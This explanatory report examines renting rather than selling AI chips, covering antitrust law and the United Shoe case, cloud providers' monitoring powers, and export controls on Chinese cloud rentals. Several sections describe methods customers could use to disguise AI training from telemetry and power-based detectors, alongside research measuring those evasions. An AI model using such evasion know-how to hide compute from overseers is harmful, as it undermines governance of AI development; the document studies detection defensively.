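# Lease-only supply of AI computing power: safety control and the antitrust record

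## What is lease-only supply of computing power, and what does antitrust law ask about it?

Lease-only supply is a supplier's policy of renting out a product but refusing to sell it. If the policy applied to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, customers would pay to use specialised chips that someone else owns. Some AI policy researchers value this arrangement because the owner can monitor a rented chip and cut off a customer who misuses it. In 1953, long before AI chips existed, an American federal court ruled against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, a dominant firm that rented out its main shoemaking machines but would not sell them.

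### Sale, physical lease and remote access

A supplier can provide computing power through sale, physical lease or remote access. In a sale, the customer owns the chips and takes them away. In a physical lease, the supplier still owns the chips, but they sit on the customer's premises. In remote access, such as cloud computing, the provider keeps the chips in its own data centre and the customer uses them over a network.

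| | Who owns the chip | Who holds it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Physical lease | Supplier | Customer | Customer directly; supplier by ending the lease and recovering the machine |
| Remote access | Provider | Provider | Provider, at once |

The last column separates the two kinds of rental. A cloud provider can close an account from its own office. A lessor whose machine sits in somebody else's building has a legal right to stop its use, but enforcing that right may take a court order and a lorry, unless the designer has built a remote lock into the chip. (A designer could build the same lock into a chip that it sells, so ownership and the power to switch off do not always go together.)

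One chip often passes through more than one of these arrangements. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes a chain in which designers and manufacturers produce the chips, data-centre operators install them in server racks, and cloud providers sell access to AI developers. A cloud company may therefore buy its chips from the designer and rent access to them to every developer it serves. Calling a chip "rented" explains little unless the reader also knows who the lessor is.

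A chip designer that rented and never sold would have the widest reach, since it would still own every chip of its design and the cloud companies themselves would be its lessees. A cloud company controls only its own fleet, and a developer it turns away can try another cloud or buy hardware. Governments could also be lessors, since they can own computing facilities and rent or grant time on them. The OECD lists public compute resources among the policies that competition agencies might support. A federal facility would differ legally from a private lessor because the American antitrust statutes do not apply to the federal government itself.

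### Leasing as an option and leasing as finance

Lease-only supply, in the strict sense, means that a supplier leases its machines and refuses to sell them. A supplier that also sells its machines falls outside the term, however large its rental business. Offering both leases and sales rarely raises concern, because a customer who finds the rent too high or the conditions too tight can buy the machine instead. The sale price therefore sets a rough limit on what the lessor can charge, and machines already sold can be resold second-hand. Lease-only supply removes both the option to buy and the second-hand market.

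Leases also differ in purpose. In much of commerce, a lease is a way of borrowing, in which the lessor keeps title to the machine as security for the rent and has little interest in how the customer uses it. A supplier that leases for the sake of control keeps title so that it can set conditions on use and take the machine back when a customer breaks them. Accountants capture part of this difference by separating finance leases, which pass most of the risks and rewards of ownership to the customer, from operating leases, which leave them with the lessor.

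The chip-leasing deals of 2026 are mostly about finance. On 10 August Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models, announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. According to NVIDIA (2026), the platforms should mobilise more than $500 billion, all of it from third parties. *AI chip financing*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains the scheme as a lease. One or more of the investment firms set up a finance vehicle, which borrows to buy chips from Nvidia and rents them to the user for a regular fee. The vehicle uses the rent to service its debt. Investors would hold that debt in layers, with junior investors taking losses first and senior investors accepting a lower return in exchange for protection.

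Beneath these layers, Nvidia itself guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease, according to Pinsent Masons. If a vehicle paid $40,000 for a chip, the guaranteed floor would be $10,000. If the chip turned out to be worth $6,000, Nvidia would bear the first loss below that floor. *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a reconstruction of the deal on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes the guarantee as covering up to 25%, which would mean that individual deals might guarantee less.

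Pinsent Masons' description makes leasing by customers sound more certain than it is. Lilly reported in *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) that the agreements were non-binding memoranda meant to help customers buy hardware. Gillespie (2026) described deals that use compute as collateral for new debt, and a borrower who pledges chips as collateral normally owns them. The parties had signed nothing when Nvidia made its announcement, according to 金融界, so customers may yet use both leasing and ownership. Either way, Nvidia sells the chip, to the AI company or to a fund. Roytburg (2026) noted that the arrangement lets customers finance chips and data centres while limiting Nvidia's risk.

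In two earlier deals, the buyer was already a fund. Valor Equity Partners manages investment vehicles that buy Nvidia chips for Elon Musk's AI company xAI to use. Apollo made the vehicles a first loan of $3.5 billion and, five weeks later in February 2026, was completing a second of $3.4 billion, according to Fintool's *Apollo Deploys $7 Billion to Finance Nvidia GPUs for Musk's xAI* (2026), an article that a software agent wrote.

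Financiers in such deals gain some power to cut a customer off, but it is triggered by a missed payment. Rigsby explains in *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* that, under the Nvidia proposal, borrowers would use system designs that Nvidia specifies and that another operator could take over, so that lenders could recover the equipment after a default. A lender would have no obvious reason to act against a customer who trains a dangerous system but pays on time. Because the lessor keeps title to the chips, it can also be unclear who is responsible for them. Pinsent Masons warns that lessor and lessee may each assume the other is responsible for export-control compliance, or for where the chips go when the lease ends, and advises them to settle both points in the contract. A lease written for finance could thus include conditions on use, if someone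 insisted on them.

### Who sells AI chips and who only rents them

Nvidia sells its AI chips. Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, also design their own, and for years they supplied those chips to outsiders only as a cloud service. If each product is judged separately, this was lease-only supply through remote access, which both companies are now giving up.

Alphabet, Google's parent, first delivered Google's chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Alphabet's finance chief did not name the customers or describe the commercial terms. Meta appears to be one buyer, since Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* also describes TPUs "sold to external customers for the first time". By the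 third quarter, sales of TPU systems had become "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud revenue, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (2026). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that the company now puts the systems in customers' data centres and offers them through other providers, which he said gives it a larger addressable market. One of those providers is Oracle, which in 2027 will become the first rival cloud to offer TPUs, according to Hale's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026).

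Customers can now buy TPUs, but only those that Google can spare. Ghoshal found that Google still kept most of its TPUs, either for its own models or to rent out through its cloud. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the company's first priority was to allocate itself the chips it needs to compete in frontier AI.

Amazon is roughly a year and a half behind. So far, customers have only been able to rent the computing power of its Trainium chip through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, according to Faisal's *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (2026). *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy first indicated in the summer of 2026 that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centres it does not operate. By November, Amazon planned to ship complete, ready-to-use systems from late 2027, and perhaps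 individual chips later. To prepare for these sales, Amazon engineers are testing Trainium in buildings that AWS did not construct and checking whether it works with different types of networking equipment, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

| Chip | Supply to outside customers, December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's processors | Sale; cloud companies rent out the chips they have bought | Outside finance for purchases or leases |
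| Google's TPU | Remote access, and since the second quarter of 2026 delivery to customers' data centres | Rental through Oracle's cloud in 2027 |
| Amazon's Trainium | Remote access only | Sale of complete systems from late 2027 |

The market is thus moving away from lease-only supply. The two companies that supplied chips this way competed against Nvidia, a larger seller, and developers who disliked their terms could use Nvidia's hardware instead. If Nvidia stopped selling, customers would have far fewer alternatives, and antitrust law treats the two situations very differently.

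### What the statutes ask

No American statute requires a firm to sell its machines rather than rent them, but three provisions affect how it may rent them. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law for the government, and private parties whose business is harmed can sue for three times their loss.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price-fixing between rivals, and judge most others by their actual effect on competition. The section applies only to agreements between separate parties. A lease is such an agreement, so the section covers the terms of a chip lease. It would also cover a pact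 among several chip designers to stop selling.

Section 2 of the same act covers what a firm does on its own. It forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. Under the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *United States v. Grinnell*, monopolisation has two elements. The firm must hold monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, and it must have gained or kept that power by something other than a superior product, business skill or historical accident. Being large or charging high prices is therefore not an offence, and a designer that wins every customer because its chip is the fastest has not broken the law.

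Antitrust law forbids exclusionary conduct, which keeps rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product. Such conduct can be hard to identify because a single lease term may both benefit customers and exclude rivals. A long rental period, for example, may lower the rent because the supplier can plan its production around it, but it may also prevent rivals from winning the customer for years. Courts therefore look at the likely effect of the terms and the business reasons the firm offers for them. They must also define the market. A firm might dominate chips for training large models, hold a smaller share of all AI chips, and be one of many suppliers of rented computing power, so the outcome can depend on which market the judge accepts.

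Section 3 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, is narrower and expressly covers leases. It forbids a supplier to lease or sell goods, or to grant a discount on them, on the condition that the customer will not use or deal in a competitor's goods, where the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition". The word "may" allows a court to step in before a monopoly exists. However, the section applies only to machinery, supplies and other commodities, and courts have held that it does not cover services. A physical lease of servers fits the wording easily. Remote access probably counts as a service, in which case a challenger would have to rely on the Sherman Act. Fewer antitrust provisions may therefore cover remote access, which is also the form of rental that gives the quickest control over use.

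The OECD notes that competition authorities in its member countries have so far taken little enforcement action over AI compute, so how antitrust law would treat a lease-only chip supplier has to be inferred from older industries. The lease terms that give a supplier control over how its chips are used may also bind customers to it. A supplier that keeps title can forbid resale, which keeps chips from reaching unknown users but also prevents a second-hand market. Such a market could be substantial for hardware that lasts, and Pinsent Masons reports that Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips remain in commercial use. A supplier that services and monitors its own machines can notice misuse, but it can also see when a customer starts to try a competitor's product. If it can withdraw a machine from a dangerous user, it can also withdraw one from a customer who is only thinking of leaving.

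## What control does a supplier keep by renting instead of selling?

A supplier that keeps title can take a machine back. It can also limit who uses the machine, where and for what purpose, and check that the customer complies. A seller can write similar conditions into a contract, but once the buyer owns the machine, the seller can usually do little more than sue.

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation put all of these controls into its standard lease, which Judge Charles Wyzanski of the federal district court in Massachusetts reprinted in his opinion in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953). United marketed 342 types of machine at the time and offered 178 of them, including the more complicated ones, only on lease. Most of its controls have a counterpart in cloud computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers, the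 firms that rent out AI chips, can see and do, based partly on six interviews with such firms.

### United's controls and their cloud counterparts

Under Article 1 of the lease, the machines remained United's "sole and exclusive property", and the customer could only use them on United's conditions. Article 2 barred the customer from altering a machine without written consent or removing its identifying plates, and required the customer to buy every spare part from United. A cloud provider also owns its chips, and it usually runs the hypervisor, the software that divides each server among customers. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and run all the software themselves, but the provider still controls the network.

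The lease also allowed a shoemaker to use each machine only in the named factory, and only for the work it was designed to do. The same article of the lease contained the full-capacity clause, which discouraged customers from using a competitor's machine. Cloud chips stay in the provider's racks, so the provider always knows where they are. It knows less about where the customer is, because a customer can log in from another country and disguise the connection.

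United barred customers from subletting its machines or passing them on, and allowed only the customers' direct employees to operate them. A cloud customer has no chip to pass on but can share an account or resell computing time. The nearest equivalent to United's ban is therefore a know-your-customer check, in which the provider establishes who the customer is and often what the service is for. Heim and colleagues would reserve the most thorough checks for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Banks already investigate high-risk clients this way, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns a company.

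Inspection is the only control that United held more strongly over its shoe machines than a cloud provider holds over its chips. Article 1 gave United's agents "free access" at all times to inspect a machine, watch it in use and determine "the nature or extent of its use". United employed 828 travelling mechanics, called roadmen, and some factories needed between two and ten of them every day. The court found that this service work gave United constant access to its customers and their problems. A roadman could see which shoes a factory was making, whereas a cloud provider can see how heavily its chips are used but does not normally look at a customer's code or data unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or the system needs repair.

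Article 10 let United attach counters that recorded the movements of a machine's parts. Nobody else could touch them, and a customer whose counter failed had to notify United immediately and explain what had happened. United needed the counts because it charged rent on many machines by the pair of shoes. A wood-heel attaching machine, for example, cost $1.25 a month plus one cent per pair. Cloud providers also meter use to bill their customers. They charge for chips by the second, hour, day or month, so they already hold much of the information a regulator would want.

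Article 11 also required customers to keep their own records. United could make each operator sign a daily record of the shoes he had worked on, and the originals had to reach its Boston office by the fifth of the following month. For an idle machine, the customer sent a form marked "Not in use". United could then compare the signed records with the counters. A cloud provider generates its own usage records, so it does not need forms from the customer, but it can ask what the customer intends to do and compare the answer with what the chips are doing.

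If a customer broke any condition, Article 12 let United immediately end the lease on every machine it covered, even if United had overlooked earlier breaches. United could also put pressure on customers by withdrawing benefits they relied on but the lease did not promise, such as repairs at no separate charge and four months a year without minimum payments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found that this power gave United more psychological and economic control than a seller would have, although United had not changed its policies according to whether it approved of a particular manufacturer. A cloud provider can close a customer's account or take a smaller step, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips available.

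Finally, United could recover its machines. When a lease ended, the customer had to return the machine to Beverly, Massachusetts, and usually pay an exit charge. If the customer kept the machine, Article 15 allowed United's agents to enter the premises and remove it. The lease ended legally as soon as United posted a letter, but the machine would keep running until somebody stopped it. American commercial law today lets a lessor repossess goods without going to court only if it can avoid a breach of the peace, so a customer who locks the doors can force a lawsuit.

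Remote access avoids this problem because the provider's management software already grants and withdraws access to particular chips. Proposals to rent AI chips to foreign customers instead of selling them rely on this difference.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Providers developed these powers for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues argue that governments should also use them to enforce rules on AI, much as they require airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The researchers propose four roles for compute providers.

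As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft, with guards and locks at the data centre and firewalls on the network. Heim and colleagues judged that these measures would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a government-backed hacking group. As a record keeper, the provider logs who used how much compute, and investigators could consult those records after an accident or a crime. Providers already do most of this.

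A provider acting as a verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their computing matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it refuses, limits or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. It could, for instance, withhold a large block of chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government of a planned training run. A provider can easily cut off an account, but in 2024 it could not cut off one particular model everywhere it ran on the provider's machines without looking at customers' code or data.

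To serve as a verifier, a provider needs some independence from its customer, which it often lacks. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Heim and colleagues warn that in such cases both sides would gain from false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections.

### What bills and hardware readings reveal

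Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much compute a customer has used. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by the time the customer had them and by each chip's useful speed. Useful speed is lower than the advertised maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a rule covers training runs of 10^26 operations or more. That was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about 289 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would owe about $139 million, an amount any provider would notice. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take more computing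 time, with 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days, or roughly 130 million chip-hours.

A bill of this kind gives an upper limit on the computing power the customer could have used for training. The customer could have completed the run, but might instead have trained several smaller models, served an existing model to the public or left some chips idle. A supplier that leases chips installed at a customer's premises can calculate the same limit, since it knows how many chips it delivered and when.

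Customers can also split a run between providers. If two providers each supplied half of the example run, each would see only 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues expected splitting to be difficult, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, and hiding a run ten times the threshold would take more than ten providers. Hiding a run only slightly over the threshold would take two. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, and share information with one another, though they note that sharing customer data between competitors could raise antitrust problems.

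A provider needs more than the bill to find out what a customer did with the rented chips. Heim and colleagues compared the kinds of information available to providers.

| Information | Does the provider already collect it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Identity | Often |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | Upper limit on compute; whether large-scale training was possible | Hardly at all |
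| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Amount and type of work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Activity inside each server | Some providers do | Amount and type of work | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Training data, model design, tests carried out | The provider does not normally see it |

A supplier can use the rows on power, traffic and server activity to work out what type of job the chips are doing, which is called workload classification. The main task is to separate training, which builds or changes a model, from inference, which uses a finished one. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that inference needs constant internet traffic to serve users, while training usually reads data stored on site. Power use also differs. Operators often install more servers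 than their power supply could feed at full load, since servers rarely all peak together. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% headroom for extra servers, because its chips peak together, while inference left about 21%.

None of these readings shows which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing could solve this by using a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove a specific fact about its work without revealing the rest. As of 2024, developers had not validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

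### Detecting disguised training

Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that could tell AI jobs apart with 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Also, nobody in the tests was trying to hide anything. Research in 2026 has dealt with both problems.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use, once a second. Their classifier used these readings to separate training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the readings from other work as training, so a large provider would still need people to check its alarms.

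They then spent five rounds devising disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the hardest tests, the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a trick the current version had not been trained on. Detection fell to between 43% and 87%. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several chips. This result matters more to a regulator because frontier training needs thousands of chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

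Training is difficult to disguise as inference because it requires an extra step. For each piece of text, inference makes one forward pass through the model, while training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A customer can spread the backward passes out or mix them with inference, but cannot train the model without them.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer controls only its own programs, so the provider can collect the readings through software that the customer cannot change. A customer with the machine on its own premises controls that software too, and could report invented numbers or replay an old recording. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware in such cases. United had the same problem with its counters, so it forbade customers to touch them and had its own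 mechanics in the factories.

A lessor of physical hardware could instead attach its own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. The most successful disguise trained only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, someone needs physical access to the hardware to attach an outside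 probe, and probably has to monitor it on site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method closer to United's comparison of counters and signed reports. The operator declares what work the chip will do, the inspector records the current during that work, and an alarm sounds if later readings differ. The inspector does not need to guess how the operator might cheat. In a test on one chip, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An operator could defeat it by secretly training during the original recording. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made one type of hidden training undetectable, with no sign that anything was wrong.

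A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than one on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, prevented detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute. The results are promising for a single cheap meter, but the power readings were simulated and the method has not been tested in a real data centre.

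Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose legitimate work uses between 1 and 1.5 joules per unit and a customer declares 100 units. An inspector would have to accept any reading up to 150 joules. The customer could do the declared work with 100 joules and use the other 50 for 100 units of hidden work, in a format that needs half a joule per unit.

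*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formula. The energy available for hidden work is the number of declared operations multiplied by the gap between the most and least energy each could have used, plus any uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. Dividing this by the least energy a hidden operation could use gives the maximum amount of hidden work, if the machine has time to do it. For Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst case was 116% of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. If the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. A lessor would therefore learn more about how much its customers compute by counting chips and hours than from a power meter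 alone.

### What cutting off access cannot undo

Delay weakens a supplier's control when the customer can keep computing during a dispute. If the customer in the earlier example had the 10,000 chips on its own premises and held off repossession for 30 days, it could perform another 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the whole run. A cloud provider could stop the same run on the day it found the breach.

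Neither kind of supplier can recall a model that the customer has already copied elsewhere. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on other suitable hardware. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary disk drive. Similarly, United could take back a machine but not the shoes the customer had made with it. A cloud provider measures the data leaving its servers and might notice a large transfer, but customers move their own files for many ordinary reasons.

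Closing the account would still stop further training on those chips, and the customer would have to find other chips to run its copy of the model. Serving a model to millions of people takes a lot of hardware, so a customer cut off by several large providers might struggle to do it. But running a single copy takes far less compute than training, and a few servers that the customer owns may be enough.

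## Has renting AI chips given governments or providers real leverage?

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after Washington restricted its more powerful chips. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), an article from the American research organisation RAND, argued that the deal gave up leverage for little benefit. The article proposed that American cloud companies keep the chips and Chinese customers pay to use them over a network.

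The proposal relies on a cloud provider having more control than a seller. A provider can end access at any stage if relations with China worsen or a threat appears. It can check its customers for links to the Chinese military, and customers find it harder to pass on rented access than a chip. Each renewal is also a chance to bargain, while a company that buys chips comes back only every three or four years to replace them. American firms would also earn money twice, when Nvidia sold the chip to a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and when that company rented it out.

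Chips have been hard to track once sold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China. Other chips arrive without a licence, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The US government cannot switch those chips off. It also could not directly switch off most of the chips that Chinese companies rented, because non-US companies held them.

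### Chinese rentals abroad

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes several of these rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent arranged to rent 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. American law allowed Chinese companies to rent these chips even though China could not import them.

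An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC identifies the Japanese provider as Datasection, a former marketing business. According to the article, Tencent's contracts ran through a third party and covered much, and possibly all, of the 15,000 chips. Malaysia also hosted this kind of business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes giant data centres there as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

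These deals differed from the RAND proposal in who held the chips. RAND had in mind American cloud companies, which Washington can regulate directly. Washington had no comparable authority over an account at Datasection. BIS could have acted indirectly, by attaching conditions on remote use to the licences for exporting chips to foreign data centres, but Tan found that it had not historically done so.

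The contracts were also much longer than the proposal assumed. Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan. A buyer that replaces its chips every three and a half years has to return to the supplier halfway through a seven-year period, while a customer with a seven-year rental does not have to return until the end. Renting on these terms therefore gave the supplier fewer chances to bargain than selling would have.

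A long contract also makes it expensive for a provider to end a lease on its own initiative, because it would lose years of rent and might owe damages unless the customer had broken a term. A government can change the law during a contract, but a foreign provider may then have to choose between complying with an American regulation and honoring a contract that its own country's courts would enforce.

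Checks on customers were weak as well. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their users run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means. When a third party arranges the rental, as in Tencent's case, the provider may have to look past its direct customer to learn who is using the chips. Tan reports no instance of a provider ending one of these rentals.

### Should Washington have left rental open?

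Some argue for letting Chinese companies rent chips because it could help the United States gather intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that trained on an American cloud might reveal its progress. But this works best for data centres in the United States, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred third countries because American agencies have less legal and practical reach there. This argument therefore supports renting from American data centres more than it supports the rentals that took place.

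The largest American cloud companies also have money at stake, having invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030. Nvidia contends that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tight controls could push data-centre owners towards Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

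Another argument is that Washington should hold the threat of ending the rentals in reserve. If Chinese AI became more threatening, it could quickly cut off a large supply of computing power, but only once. Acting early would use up the threat for a small gain and might provoke retaliation. In 2025, when the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

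If a government or provider waits to cut off a customer, the customer keeps computing in the meantime, and a later cut-off cannot take back the models it has already copied to its own machines. The threat of a cut-off is most useful against a customer who needs the chips continuously, for instance to serve a model to the public or to train its successor.

Opponents of open rental point first to an inconsistency in American law, which stopped a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip remotely. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored a bill on the subject, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Remote access is enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence, though not for weapons that need a chip on board. Opponents also argue that American chips were helping Chinese developers catch up with their American rivals and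 take their customers.

An argument directly opposed to RAND's is that unrestricted rental has reduced American leverage in bargaining with China. Washington has used chip licences in negotiations with Beijing, partly to secure rare earths. If Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, they have less need for permission to buy the slower H200, so the licence is worth less as a concession.

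How much this matters depends on the size of the rentals, and Tan doubts that the individual ones were large enough to be alarming. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. But Tencent's deal was more than six times as large, and customers of that size can do much more.

### American rules before November 2026

For years BIS treated computing power as a service outside its export rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Companies needed a licence to ship a chip to a restricted country, but not to let someone there use one remotely.

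The US government first tried to find out who the customers were. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, which it proposed in January 2024. The proposal would have required providers to run customer-identification programmes, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

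The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version, and Trump's repeal of the 2023 order removed the basis for the training reports. In May 2026, Tan still described identity checks as something new legislation would require of cloud providers.

The more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided countries into three groups and set up a licensing system for advanced chips, with a special route for approved data centres. Tan says it took limited steps towards restricting cloud access. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which had never taken effect.

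Congress meanwhile considered changing the definition of an export. The Remote Access Security Act of 2024 passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A revised bill, H.R. 2683, has since passed the House and would let BIS treat remote access to computing power as an export, whether the chips are abroad or in the United States. If BIS issued regulations, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed, and those that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as upcoming legislation.

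### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted before the Senate, with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The section on rentals, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, requires a licence for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

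*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An operator must count the capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. It therefore cannot stay under the threshold merely by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

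The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after export. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese banks and two years later rents a large block of them to Tencent. The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer would then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. United Shoe restricted how customers used its machines through its leases, whereas this regulation restricts the use of chips that customers have bought.

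To comply, providers need to know who their customers are. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), directs data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether companies in the restricted countries own their customers, directly or indirectly. This revives part of the abandoned identification proposal for foreign data centres. Customers can still hide who owns them or where they are, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, so much of the work will fall on the providers.

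A provider can usually apply the rule by knowing where the customer is headquartered and how many chips it uses, without looking at what the customer runs. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what the chips are doing or trust the customer's description.

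Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. Data centres that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off a machine in Johor or Jakarta, and its threat is to withhold future shipments. An operator that plans to keep buying American chips therefore has a stronger reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it wants.

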